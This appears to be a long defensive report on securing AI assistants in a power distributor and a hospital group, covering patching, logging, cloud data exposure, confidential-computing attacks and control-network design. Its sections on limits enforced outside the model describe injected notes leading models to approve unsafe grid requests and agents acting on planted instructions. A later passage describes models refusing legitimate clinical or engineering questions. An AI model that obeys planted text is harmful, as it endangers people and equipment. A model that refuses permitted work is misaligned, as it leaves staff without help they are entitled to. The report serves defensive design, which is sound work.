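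An operator that installs only updates marked as security fixes would have left Ollama vulnerable for more than two months. Updating the model server every month is safer, even when the release notes list no security fixes. Waiting a week before installing each new release would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, because the project found the infected releases within hours. But when a flaw has been announced in a server that many people can reach, waiting a week is riskier than installing the fix early, so staff should install it within a day or two, after checking its source.

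As with the SharePoint servers, owners may have to replace keys after patching. Cyera advises doing so for every Ollama server that was open to the internet.

### Updates for a disconnected system

If staff at a disconnected site carry in updates every 90 days and fixes appear at random times, a fix waits 45 days on average and 90 at worst. Monthly transfers cut the average to 15 days.

The Ollama flaw shows why it matters which updates staff carry in. Staff who update on the first day of each quarter and take the newest version would have closed the flaw on 1 April, a month before it was announced, if version 0.17.1 was out by then. If they carried in only announced security fixes, they would have waited until 1 July, 61 days after the announcement.

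Isolating a server can outweigh the delay in patching it because fewer computers can then be used to exploit a flaw. Suppose 2,000 office computers can contact a distributor's server, and staff patch it after seven days. If the server is isolated, only 12 control room screens can contact it, but staff patch it after 45 days.

- **Connected:** 2,000 computers × 7 days = 14,000 computer-days of exposure.
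- **Isolated:** 12 computers × 45 days = 540 computer-days.

The isolated server has about one twenty-sixth of the exposure despite waiting more than six times as long. The advantage is probably larger in practice, because a control room screen that receives no email is harder to take over than an office laptop.

The isolated server is more exposed, however, to a flaw that a malicious document can trigger. If both servers read the same 100 outside documents a day, the connected one reads 700 before the fix arrives and the isolated one reads 4,500. Isolation would still make it hard to get stolen data out. Disconnection therefore suits a system with few users and few imported files, but is a poor fit for the hospital group, which receives letters from outside clinics all day.

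The transfer can also carry an infection. Stuxnet, the program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and was discovered in 2010, could spread on USB sticks. Staff may also carry in an infected update that passes every check, as LiteLLM's signed release in October would have. That release could not have sent the stolen keys directly to the attacker from an isolated server, but a USB stick taken back to the office could carry data out.

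The distributor can lower this risk by using one computer only for transfers. Staff download updates there, verify and scan them, and leave them for a week before scanning again. They copy the files to a write-once disc, compare the hashes on the isolated side and never bring the disc back. They should stop if the disc holds an extra file or a hash has changed. Staff also need a procedure for urgent transfers outside the schedule, or fixes for the worst flaws will also be subject to the 90-day wait.

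### Watching for misuse without a provider

Large AI providers close abusive accounts, limit how many requests an account can send, and run security and fraud teams. SentinelLABS notes that self-run servers lack this oversight. If an intruder uses the distributor's model to write phishing emails, no outside company will alert the distributor.

An operator that runs its own model loses the provider's monitoring, which would catch only some misuse by staff. A provider looks mainly for patterns such as fraud or hacking and can't know that a hospital receptionist has no reason to read a surgeon's patient records. The hospital has to check for that kind of misuse wherever the model runs. If it runs the model itself, it also has to look for the patterns the provider would have looked for, which requires records that a model server may not keep by default.

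| What to log | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The account, device and time of each question | A stolen staff login, or a program sending requests all night |
| The documents or records the assistant retrieved | Someone collecting network plans or patient files; the source of a bad answer |
| Each tool call and its result | An agent acting on planted instructions |
| Models added, changed or removed, with their hashes | A stranger's model, or altered weights |
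| Administrator and supplier logins | Access without a booked job |
| Outgoing connections that the firewall blocked | A backdoor or infected package trying to contact its owner |

The server should send these logs to another machine as they are written, because an intruder with control of the server can delete the local copy. Someone also has to read them. The distributor could set automatic alerts for a new model, a blocked outgoing connection or an account that retrieves ten times its usual number of documents, and have one person review the rest of the logs each week.

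Full logs create a new store of sensitive material. At a hospital, the text of every question may amount to a second, less protected patient record. Deleting the text after a month and the other details after a year would reduce that risk, if the law allows it. However, the text might then be gone before anyone notices a compromise, since the traces that Rapid7 found had gone unnoticed for more than a month.

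### Retiring the server

An old server becomes dangerous when everyone assumes that someone else has dealt with it. LiteLLM's staff knew in May that they had to revoke the published key, but they never did, and the attacker used it 136 days later to get into an experimental tool. Cornelißen similarly advises Ollama owners to look for rented machines that a colleague once set up for testing.

Before turning the server off, the distributor should cancel the server's logins on the historian, maintenance log and outage report systems themselves, because deleting the passwords from the server leaves any stolen copies valid. Staff should also remove the server's firewall rules, or a later machine that gets the same network address will inherit its access. They must also delete the hardware supplier's account.

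Besides a public model, the disks may contain old questions and answers, the searchable copy of the operator's documents, and weights that the operator trained on its own data, from which an attacker might recover some of that data. Staff should erase or destroy the disks before the machine goes back to a leasing company, and do the same with backups once any legal retention period ends. If they encrypted the disks at installation, destroying the key makes the contents unreadable, even on a drive too faulty to erase.

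The operator should keep an alert on the cancelled accounts for a year or so. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use them, so even one login attempt means that someone has an old password or that a forgotten copy of the server is still running.

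## Depending on a model hosted elsewhere

A hospital that uses a cloud model has no model server to patch or retire, but it sends patients' details to other companies and relies on them to keep the service available. The fictional hospital group can limit both risks, but it first has to know where its text goes.

### One request and the copies it leaves

Suppose an on-call doctor at home asks the assistant whether a patient on the way to hospital has ever reacted badly to an antibiotic. The assistant's supplier runs its application in the cloud, and the application uses a model on Amazon Bedrock.

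1. The doctor logs in, and a login service gives her browser a token.
2. The application uses its own credential to search the hospital group's record system and fetches passages about allergies and past prescriptions.
3. It adds those passages and its standing instructions to the question. A question of fifteen words may now have twenty pages of medical history attached.
4. It encrypts everything and sends it to Bedrock with a second credential, which identifies the supplier's account but not the doctor.
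5. Bedrock decrypts the request, checks the credential and passes the text to a model server, which needs it in readable form while the model writes an answer.
6. The answer travels back to the application and then to the doctor's screen.

| Place | Who could read or change the text | What may remain there |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's computer | Anyone who controls the computer or her login session | The answer, in the browser's stored files |
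| Hospital network | Administrators, and any security filter that decrypts web traffic to inspect it | A log of the passages the application fetched |
| Supplier's application | The supplier's staff, and anyone who takes over their accounts | Questions and answers, if the supplier logs them |
| Links between the companies | Nobody, if the encryption works, though an attacker could cut a link | Addresses and times |
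| Model service | The provider's software, and its staff if its controls allow | Billing records, and possibly the text |

Amazon promises that neither its staff nor the model's developer can see customers' content, including while a model on Bedrock is answering. That promise doesn't cover the supplier's application, which handles the same text and probably has a smaller security team. The hospital group should question the supplier at least as closely as it questions Amazon.

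A thief with the Bedrock credential can run up a bill, but can read earlier questions only if the account stores them and the credential gives access to them. A thief with the record system credential, which has to work from outside the hospital network, can read patients' records without using the model.

### Limiting what others can see and keep

The group can start with the network. Requests normally reach a cloud model over the public internet, protected by encryption. Large cloud providers also sell private links, which connect a customer's network to a service without using the public internet. The main benefit is that each end can then refuse requests from anywhere else, so a thief outside the link cannot use a stolen credential. The connection between the supplier's application and the record system needs this most. A private link hides nothing from the provider and, like the private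 mobile network in Poland, does not protect against an attacker who already controls a computer at one end.

Many AI services let software log in with an API key, a long password that works until someone cancels it. LiteLLM's forgotten key still worked after 136 days. It is safer for the application to prove its identity to a login service and receive a credential that expires after, say, an hour, so that a stolen copy works for at most that long. But an attacker who controls the application can request a new one, so the group should also restrict what each credential permits. The Bedrock credential should allow access to one model, with a daily spending limit, and should not allow anyone to read logs or change settings. With a separate credential for each hospital, staff could cancel one without stopping the assistant in the other three.

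The application can also remove data before sending it. CISA advises infrastructure operators not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially models hosted by outside parties. A hospital's AI assistant couldn't read patient records if it followed this advice strictly, but it can send the model much less of each record. Answering the doctor's question requires the patient's allergies and prescriptions, not their address or a psychiatrist's notes. Software can also replace names with codes and restore the names in the answer.

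Such software misses some identifying details. If it finds 99% of them and a note contains 20, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Removing ages and dates can make the medical advice worse, and an unusual illness in a small town may identify a patient even when every name is gone. The group should therefore still treat what it sends as patient data and keep its privacy contracts in place.

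If the fictional distributor had to use the cloud, it would face a different problem, the exposure of its engineering data. CISA singles out network diagrams, equipment inventories and similar data because they stay useful to attackers. A diagram may be accurate for decades, whereas a voltage reading is soon out of date. Replacing substation names with codes helps little if an attacker can recognise the grid from its layout.

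Retention terms determine how much a later breach at the provider would expose. A provider that promises not to train on customers' data may still store it. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's standard terms let it keep requests from customers' software for up to 30 days to check for abuse. If an assistant handles 1,000 patients a day on such terms, the provider may hold details of up to 30,000 patients at any time. A court can also lengthen the period. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve data it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with a zero-retention agreement, under which it keeps no copies. The hospital group should ask for such an agreement and require the supplier to delete its own logs on a schedule.

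Finally, the group should use a fixed version of the model. Some providers offer a general model name that always points to the newest release, and dated versions that stay the same until they are retired. If the group uses the general name, the assistant could start summarising allergies differently overnight. A dated version lets the group repeat its tests on past consultations before switching. The provider may still change the filters and other software around the model, and it will eventually retire the version, so the contract should guarantee several months' notice of both.

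### Hardware that keeps data encrypted in use

Confidential computing limits what a provider is technically able to do with a customer's text, whereas a contract limits only what the provider is allowed to do with text it can read. The processor encrypts the memory that a customer's program uses and blocks all other software on the machine, including the provider's, from reading it. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment (TEE). Recent NVIDIA chips extend this protection to GPUs, the processors that run large models. *OTRO* (2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google are building services this way, and that methods for computing directly on encrypted data are too slow for interactive use.

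The customer also needs evidence that the protection is switched on, which the hardware provides through remote attestation. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes this process for its own chips. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip. When the machine starts, the hardware takes measurements of the loaded software, similar to file hashes, and signs them. A verification service checks the signature and compares the measurements with known good values. The machine receives secrets, such as the key that decrypts the model, only if the measurements match. The check usually happens once, at startup, so it doesn't slow down individual requests.

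Attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version. A model server with a memory flaw like Ollama's would pass the check, and so would one designed to save every question. Somebody the hospital group trusts has to examine the software behind the approved measurements, and examine it again after each update. NVIDIA's part of the system is harder to examine because it is proprietary and highly complex, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

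Speed is no longer a strong objection to this protection. When NVIDIA tested it on a large Qwen model, it reduced output by 1.0–7.5%, depending on the length and number of requests. Even the largest of those losses would add less than a second to a ten-second answer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of 1–3% with well-configured software but 30–40% with standard settings. Both sources have an interest in the results, since NVIDIA sells the chips and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai.

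### Physical attacks and the chipmakers' replies

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat this protection cheaply. In both main attacks, they placed a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The board for one of them, Battering RAM, cost less than €50, according to KU Leuven, which developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. The attack worked on Intel and AMD servers and left no trace. It required only limited access to the motherboard, which a data centre maintenance worker might have.

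Battering RAM worked only with an older type of memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked servers with the current type, using equipment that cost under $1,000. They needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system. They also extracted keys that Intel machines use for attestation, which let them pass NVIDIA's check while running a model with no protection.

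An attacker can obtain such a key from their own server, without entering the provider's data centre, but would then have to get the hospital's requests sent to their machine. That is hard for an outsider but easy for a dishonest company that rents out computing power. A hospital whose requests go to a large cloud provider is therefore safer than one whose supplier rents the cheapest "confidential" machines it can find.

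Both attacks work because the processor encrypts identical data at the same memory address the same way each time, so someone watching the memory can recognise repetitions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend toward designs that give up resistance to physical attack for very low overhead. Fixing this weakness in the encryption requires new hardware, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for that.

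The chipmakers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) declined to register Battering RAM as a vulnerability, although it noted that an optional integrity mode on newer processors gives additional protection against that kind of attack. It took the same position on TEE.fail. In a technical paper the following April, Intel (2026) rated its protection of confidentiality against physical attacks as "partial". AMD planned no fix for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

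Schneier (2025) objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this technology is supposed to withstand physical access. His objection is fair when vendors promise protection from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the servers. But the hospital group is far more likely to face remote attackers and curious administrators, whom the encryption still obstructs, than someone opening a server in a guarded data centre.

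A flaw called Fabricked, which researchers from ETH Zurich made public in 2026, is more worrying in that respect. Tom's Hardware reports that it let a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports, without physical access. But the flaw could be fixed, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists updates for some server processors from late 2025, months before the flaw became public. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, published in August 2026, lists updates for a different flaw that requires physical access, even though AMD considered that attack out of scope. Whether AMD fixes a flaw seems to depend on whether new firmware can solve the problem. The hospital group can require a minimum firmware version in the attestation check, so that its data never goes to an unpatched machine.

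Nothing similar is available for Battering RAM and TEE.fail, so the interim answer is to prove who has custody of the machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out Intel's draft standard for a signed statement of ownership. Sakurai's version covers several manufacturers' processors. The organisation that runs a machine signs its unique chip number, and the customer's software compares that number with the one in the attestation report, which takes about five milliseconds. This would expose a machine held by an unknown party. However, the customer again has to trust the provider's physical security and staff, which confidential computing was meant to make unnecessary.

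### Hours without the service

Encryption does not help a doctor whose request gets no answer. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for 0.001 × 8,760 hours, or about 8.8 hours a year, and the doctor's request needs several services at once. If the hospital's internet connection, the login service and the model each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all three work together 0.999³ = 99.7% of the time, which leaves about 26 hours a year without the assistant. Adding the supplier's application, if it is equally reliable, raises the total to about 35 hours. If the hospital sees 1,000 emergency patients a day, nearly 1,500 would arrive during those hours.

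Outages are spread unevenly over time. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a failure in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025 that lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes, though not every service was affected throughout. That one event could use up more than a year and a half of the downtime that 99.9% availability allows. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that users lost access to ChatGPT and Perplexity, among many other services. A hospital with no AWS contract could still have lost its AI assistant if the assistant's provider relied on AWS.

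AI services also have outages of their own. On 10 June 2025, many requests to OpenAI's models failed over more than ten hours. Shorter faults are more common, and IsAIDownNow recorded three in one week of November 2026. Errors occurred across Claude models for 1 hour 18 minutes on Monday 23 November, during the morning in Europe (*Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026*, 2026), on Claude Haiku 5.5 for 32 minutes the next day (*Anthropic API problems on 24 November 2026*, 2026), and on Claude Fable 5.2 for 16 minutes on 27 November (*Anthropic API problems on 27 November 2026*, 2026).

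| Incident | Recorded length | Share of the 8.8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | 14 h 32 min | 166% |
| Several Claude models, 23 November 2026 | 1 h 18 min | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, 24 November 2026 | 32 min | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 27 November 2026 | 16 min | 3% |

A customer that used only Fable 5.2 had 94 minutes of trouble that week, when a 99.9% service would average 10. This figure probably overstates the effect, because the site showed for each incident that some users were reporting problems, and Anthropic deployed its fixes within 6 to 18 minutes of the first report. One bad week also isn't enough to estimate a yearly rate. If three in ten requests fail at random and the application tries each one up to three times, only 2.7% go unanswered, but retrying doesn't help when the whole service is down.

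A second provider helps only if it fails at different times from the first. Two services that are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently would both be down for about 32 seconds a year. If one failure in ten has a common cause, such as an outage in a cloud region they share, that adds about 53 minutes. The group should ask which cloud region and login service its backup model uses, and test the model on past consultations to check that it performs well enough. An availability guarantee is a poor substitute for a backup, because it usually entitles the customer only to a partial refund. Staff must still be able to work without a model when both services are down.

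### Withdrawal by a supplier or a government

A supplier can also stop the service on purpose. Nayara Energy, which is 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, runs one of India's largest oil refineries and more than 6,000 filling stations. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and a few days later Microsoft suspended its services to the company. Employees lost access to their email and Microsoft Teams.

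Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had cut off services Nayara had paid for, without notice and although neither Indian nor US law required it. Microsoft, however, does business in the EU and risks penalties there if it breaches sanctions. It restored the services around 30 July, after roughly eight days. A service with 99.9% uptime would be down for that long in total over 22 years. The suspension affected office software rather than refinery controls, but an AI assistant in the same cloud account could also have been cut off.

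CISA warns operators that a foreign supplier may have to follow its own government's directions even when these conflict with the customer's interests. A domestic supplier isn't always safer. *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) reports that on 27 February 2026, President Trump told every US federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. That instruction would have applied to a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital regardless of how well its assistant worked.

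The hospital group can negotiate a notice period, but sanctions or a government order may override it. The group gains more by keeping the assistant's instructions, reference documents and test cases in a form that works with another model. An open-weight model that several cloud companies offer is the easiest to move from one host to another.

### A supplier's influence over its model

The federal order grew out of a dispute over who decides how a model may be used. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in letters dated 3 March 2026, the first time it had applied the label to an American company. Anthropic sued in two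 federal courts six days later. The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision in June, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026).

In August, a federal court in California ruled that one supply chain risk designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, which Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* describes as public comments about safe uses of Claude. But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and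 the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The security argument has a technical basis. A developer decides in training what its model will refuse to do, and it may be able to change or withdraw the model later. Customers can't read those decisions in the weights, so they may first discover one during an emergency. But every developer has this influence, including those that accept all of the Pentagon's terms, so the influence alone can't justify singling out one company. A government could answer that a supplier is more likely to act on its objections to certain uses if it has stated them openly. Anthropic could reply that this punishes it for a public statement about safety, which is close to what the California court found. Both rulings could be right, since the government could use a real risk as a pretext.

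A hospital is more likely to see this influence in small ways. A model trained to avoid questions about poisons might refuse to tell an emergency doctor what dose of a drug is lethal. At the distributor, a model might decline to explain a weakness in the company's own substation equipment. Staff can test for such refusals with awkward but legitimate questions. A dated model version reduces the chance that new refusals appear without warning. A downloaded open-weight model reduces it further because the developer can't change the operator's copy, although refusals from the original training remain.

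## Connecting a model to control systems and limiting what it may do

An operator can't be sure how a model will behave, because a supplier may change it or an attacker may manipulate its output with planted text. But the operator decides what the model connects to and what its accounts may change. These decisions matter most at the edge of the control network, because a wrong output that enters that network can move equipment.

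### Government guidance on connections and authority

CISA published the main official guidance on 3 December 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and one agency each from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The voluntary guidance covers machine learning, language models and AI agents in operational technology, and operators may also apply it to older rule-based automation.

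The agencies prefer that the control network push data out to a separate AI system, so that the AI system needs no standing access to the control network. Any new path, such as remote access, should go through the operator's existing buffer zone or jump host. A buffer zone, or demilitarised zone (DMZ), is a separate network segment between the control network and everything else. A jump host is a well-protected computer in that zone that all remote logins must pass through.

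Staff can put recommendations from advisory systems, which the agencies call passive AI, through their normal change procedures. For systems that exercise control, or active AI, the agencies advise operators to limit use without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They are firmest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, where safety means preventing physical harm to people or property. A language model should therefore not decide whether a line is safe to energise while a crew is working on it, but it may draft a switching plan for an engineer to check.

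In its announcement of the guidance, NSA (2025) advises operators to add AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. This advice matters for the fictional distributor because conventional software can already work out many switching routes. The assistant is worth having mainly because it can read material that conventional software can't, such as customers' outage reports.

Two 2026 publications give more detail on network design, although neither focuses on AI. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partners wrote *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which sets goals rather than minimum requirements. They want every connection to start from inside the control network, so that its firewall has no inbound ports open to outsiders. They also advise against giving monitoring and analytics systems any direct control over equipment.

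The second is *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which CISA wrote with the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State. Under zero trust, nobody gets access just for being inside the network, and designers assume that an attacker has already broken in. The agencies warn against copying office security into operational technology unchanged. For example, digitally signing a command is usually safer than encrypting it, because equipment can still read an unencrypted command after a security certificate expires.

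### A connection design for the distributor

Suppose a tree brings down a power line. In a sound design, information would travel from the line to the assistant and back to the breakers in these steps.

1. Sensors report to SCADA, and the historian inside the control network stores the readings.
2. Once a minute, a program sends new readings through a data diode to a copy of the historian in the buffer zone. A data diode is a one-way transfer link whose hardware can't carry traffic backwards, whatever its settings.
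3. The assistant's server, on the office side, logs in to the copy and fetches the last hour of readings for the area. The firewall limits the server to its three data sources.
4. The assistant suggests a route and shows the engineer which documents it used and how old the readings are.
5. The engineer enters the suggested steps into conventional grid software inside the control network. The software calculates the load on each cable, using live readings and the protected equipment register.
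6. If the result is safe, the engineer logs in to SCADA with a separate account and a second proof of identity, and operates the switches. The assistant has no account there.

NCSC recommends this arrangement for the historian, with office systems querying only the copy. CISA's zero trust guide adds that the office and control networks should not share a login system. With separate login systems, an intruder who steals an engineer's office password can't use it to open a breaker.

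The one-way link adds little delay. If the readings are up to 60 seconds old, the model takes 20 seconds to answer, and the engineer needs three minutes to enter and check the steps, the whole process takes at most 4 minutes 20 seconds, most of which is the engineer's work.

| Element | Remote route it closes | Cost in delay and usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| One-way transfer | From a compromised model or office computer back through the data link | Readings arrive up to a minute late, and the assistant can't request a new measurement |
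| Historian copy in the buffer zone | Direct queries from the office into the control network | Staff must maintain a second database, and the assistant sees only the data they chose to copy |
| Firewall around the model server | Logins from the internet and data theft to outside addresses | The assistant can't look anything up online, and staff must bring in updates |
| Engineer who checks and enters each step | From a manipulated answer straight to a breaker | About three minutes per fault, and occasional typing errors |
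| Separate, authenticated command path | From a stolen office password to SCADA | An extra login, and staff need an emergency way in if the login system fails |

None of these elements stops false information that travels in the permitted direction. If an attacker falsifies a sensor reading, the diode still delivers it to the historian copy. NCSC points out that a diode enforces only the direction of traffic and doesn't provide the other protections of a full security boundary.

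NCSC advises against using two opposing diodes with software on the trusted side to process what arrives. The distributor may later want to add an inward diode so that suggestions appear in SCADA without retyping, but this would restore the two-way connection that the first diode was there to prevent. A single outward diode is useful in an emergency because staff can cut every other link to the control network and still watch the grid from outside.

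The hospital group's assistant has to send draft notes back to the record system, so one-way transfer doesn't suit it. The group can instead give the assistant one credential that only reads records and another that only adds drafts to a holding area, where they wait for a clinician's signature. Neither credential can change an existing entry.

### Four levels of authority

An operator can give an AI system more or less freedom to act. The table shows four levels, with examples from the two organisations.

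| Level | What the system may do | Distributor | Hospital group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Find and summarise information | Lists open faults and past repairs | Finds a patient's earlier prescriptions |
| Recommend | Propose an action for a person to carry out | Suggests a switching route | Suggests a triage priority |
| Act within fixed limits | Carry out actions from a short list, up to limits that other software enforces | Closes certain remote switches, affecting at most 2,000 customers at a time | Moves a patient up the queue but never down |
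| Act freely | Do anything its accounts permit | Operates any breaker | Sets every patient's priority |

An assistant whose account can operate any breaker is at the top level, even if managers have told it only to recommend. OT equipment can enforce finer limits than many office systems. CISA's zero trust guide describes setting separate read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller, so an account could read all of a substation's data points but change only one setting. The assistant should have its own identity in the logs, as the December guidance recommends, so investigators can tell its actions from an engineer's.

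If an assistant starts taking actions, the distributor should treat it as control equipment, because it is no longer the kind of analytics system NCSC has in mind. Under the zero trust guide, engineering, safety, operations and maintenance reviewers would assess any change to it, and staff would back up the system before and after each change. This is slower than updating an office assistant, which is a good reason to limit the assistant to recommendations unless letting it act brings a clear benefit.

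### What human approval catches

When an AI system only recommends actions, the main safeguard is the person who approves each one. If the system makes 10,000 recommendations a month and 0.1% of them are harmful, that person has to catch 10 harmful recommendations a month.

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 harmful recommendations a month.

A reviewer who catches 90% of these still misses an average of one a month. If the misses are random, the chance of at least one in any given month is about 63%.

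Even this takes 333 hours a month for 10,000 recommendations at two minutes each, which is full-time work for about two people. The work is also discouraging, because 999 out of every 1,000 recommendations are sound. If reviewers wrongly reject just 1% of the sound ones, they make about 100 mistaken rejections a month and only 9 correct ones, and colleagues would soon ask them to stop causing delays.

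A second reviewer helps less than a fully independent check would, because both reviewers see the same screen and the same plausible explanation. If the first reviewer misses one harmful recommendation a month, a second who independently caught 90% of those would let one through every ten months. A second who caught only half would let one through every two months.

The 90% figure is an assumption, and research on automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, suggests it may be too high. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid. For events the aid missed, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it.

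Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's wrong suggestions. In a 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested classifications that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

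Neither experiment involved control room staff, who may do better because they can compare a suggestion with live readings, though a storm may leave them no time for that. If the distributor's engineers caught only half of the harmful recommendations, five a month would get through. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against something independent, such as a voltage reading or the sound of a machine. It also warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment by hand.

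The distributor can measure its engineers' catch rate by mixing known bad suggestions into simulator exercises. If engineers catch 45 out of 50, the true rate is probably between 78% and 97%. With ten harmful recommendations a month, they would miss between 0.3 and 2.2 on average.

### Limits enforced outside the model

Planted text that changes what a model tries to do can't change the limits enforced by separate software. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) tested such a check on a small simulated grid. The AI agent has no credentials for the equipment. It proposes a command, and a separate program calculates how the command would affect the grid. The program releases the command only if no line would overload, no part of the grid would be cut off and a few other limits hold. Otherwise, the program withholds the command and a person takes over.

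Rafy simulated an agent under attack with a random generator rather than a real language model. The generator made 421 unsafe proposals in 500 trials. A check that only verified the format of commands let all 421 through, and a filter for suspicious text let 210 through. The grid calculation stopped all 421, usually in less than half a millisecond.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same grid model was used both to label proposals as unsafe and to decide which to release. When the lines could carry 20% less than the program assumed, the program accepted 30% of unsafe actions. A false cable limit in the distributor's equipment register would cause the same kind of failure.

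A check can also fail because it relies on the same false data as the agent. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, simulated a distribution grid with 26 solar installations and 1,654 requests to let some of them export more power, each close to the voltage limit. When the solar data was falsified, a grid calculation approved 95% of the unsafe requests, even though it included a standard test for bad data. Adding a check based on customers' electricity meters, whose readings arrived by another route, reduced this to 3.1%.

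The separate check refused 22% of safe requests, all of them within 1% of the limit. It was also weaker against attacks designed to defeat it, which got 20% of unsafe requests through. A rival method fed the same meter readings into the main grid estimate instead of checking them separately, and attacks designed for that method got 78% of unsafe requests through. Protection therefore depends on keeping the extra readings separate as well as on having them.

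The table uses these miss rates to add an outside check to the earlier calculation. It starts with ten harmful recommendations a month and assumes that the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the check's.

| Safeguards | Harmful actions per month |
|---|---|
| Reviewer who catches 90% | 1 |
| Calculation using the same falsified data as the agent (misses 95%), then the reviewer | 0.95 |
| Calculation that overestimates line capacity (misses 30%), then the reviewer | 0.3 |
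| Calculation plus separate meters (misses 3.1%), then the reviewer | 0.03 |

The rate in the last row equals about one harmful action every 32 months. Real rates would differ, since both studies were simulations and Xia deliberately chose difficult requests. Still, the second row shows that a check can look rigorous and add almost no protection. The distributor's grid software uses the same SCADA readings that feed the historian copy, so a falsified reading could mislead both the assistant and the check. Customers' meters could provide an independent comparison if their readings arrive quickly enough.

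Xia also tested Claude models as the agent. They often compared the grid estimate with the meters without being told to, but an injected note or an error in the records led them to approve unsafe requests. The enforced check blocked nearly all of these requests. When Xia offered the agents the check as a tool, they used it in 93–100% of cases, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. The check itself missed the remaining violations.

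In this experiment, the quality of the check mattered more than whether the model was required to use it. But an operator can't count on every future model, or one under a new kind of attack, to keep using an optional tool, and making the check compulsory takes little extra work once it exists.

Training alone is a weak substitute for enforced limits on what a model may do. The 2026 paper *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* notes that a grid controller trained with heavy penalties for unsafe actions may still choose them in unfamiliar conditions. The paper's design passes every action through a fixed safety layer.

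The simplest limits need very little data. The distributor could cap the number of customers that one command affects, allow only one command a minute, and refuse to energise any line where a crew has registered work. The first two would still work if every sensor reading were false. For equipment whose output can change gradually, such as batteries, the system can carry out a quarter of a request, measure the result and continue only if it matches the prediction. That doesn't work for a breaker, which is either open or closed.

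### When waiting for a person does harm

Some decisions, such as disconnecting a damaged line or balancing thousands of home batteries, can't wait for approval. Requiring approval also causes delays in the storm example. If one engineer spends three minutes on each of thirty faults, the last district waits 90 minutes for a decision. If software handled twenty routine faults by itself, that wait would fall to 30 minutes.

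Attackers are also getting faster. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that, in an isolated laboratory run by the consultancy Booz Allen, AI models got from a compromised network perimeter to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. An on-call engineer who needs twenty minutes to reach a computer would be too late to prevent this. CISA warned in an alert of 30 November that AI tools have increased the speed and scale of intrusions, according to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026).

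This is a good argument for automation but a weaker one for giving a language model control. Relays follow fixed rules, and so can software that reconnects customers after a simple fault. If the distributor lets the assistant decide which faults are routine, an attacker could mislead it into treating a dangerous fault as routine. Conventional software should make that decision using rules the assistant can't edit.

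For defence against intruders, the best actions to automate are those that do little harm when taken by mistake. Suspending a supplier's remote login for an hour usually does little harm. Cutting a control centre off from its substations can do much more, and CISA's zero trust guide warns that aggressive isolation can itself disrupt critical processes or cause accidents. Operators can decide before an incident which links software may cut at once and which need a phone call first.

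### Evidence before granting more authority

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents from six agencies in five countries. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the guidance recommends starting with lower-risk tasks and expanding step by step. An operator still has to decide what would justify each step.

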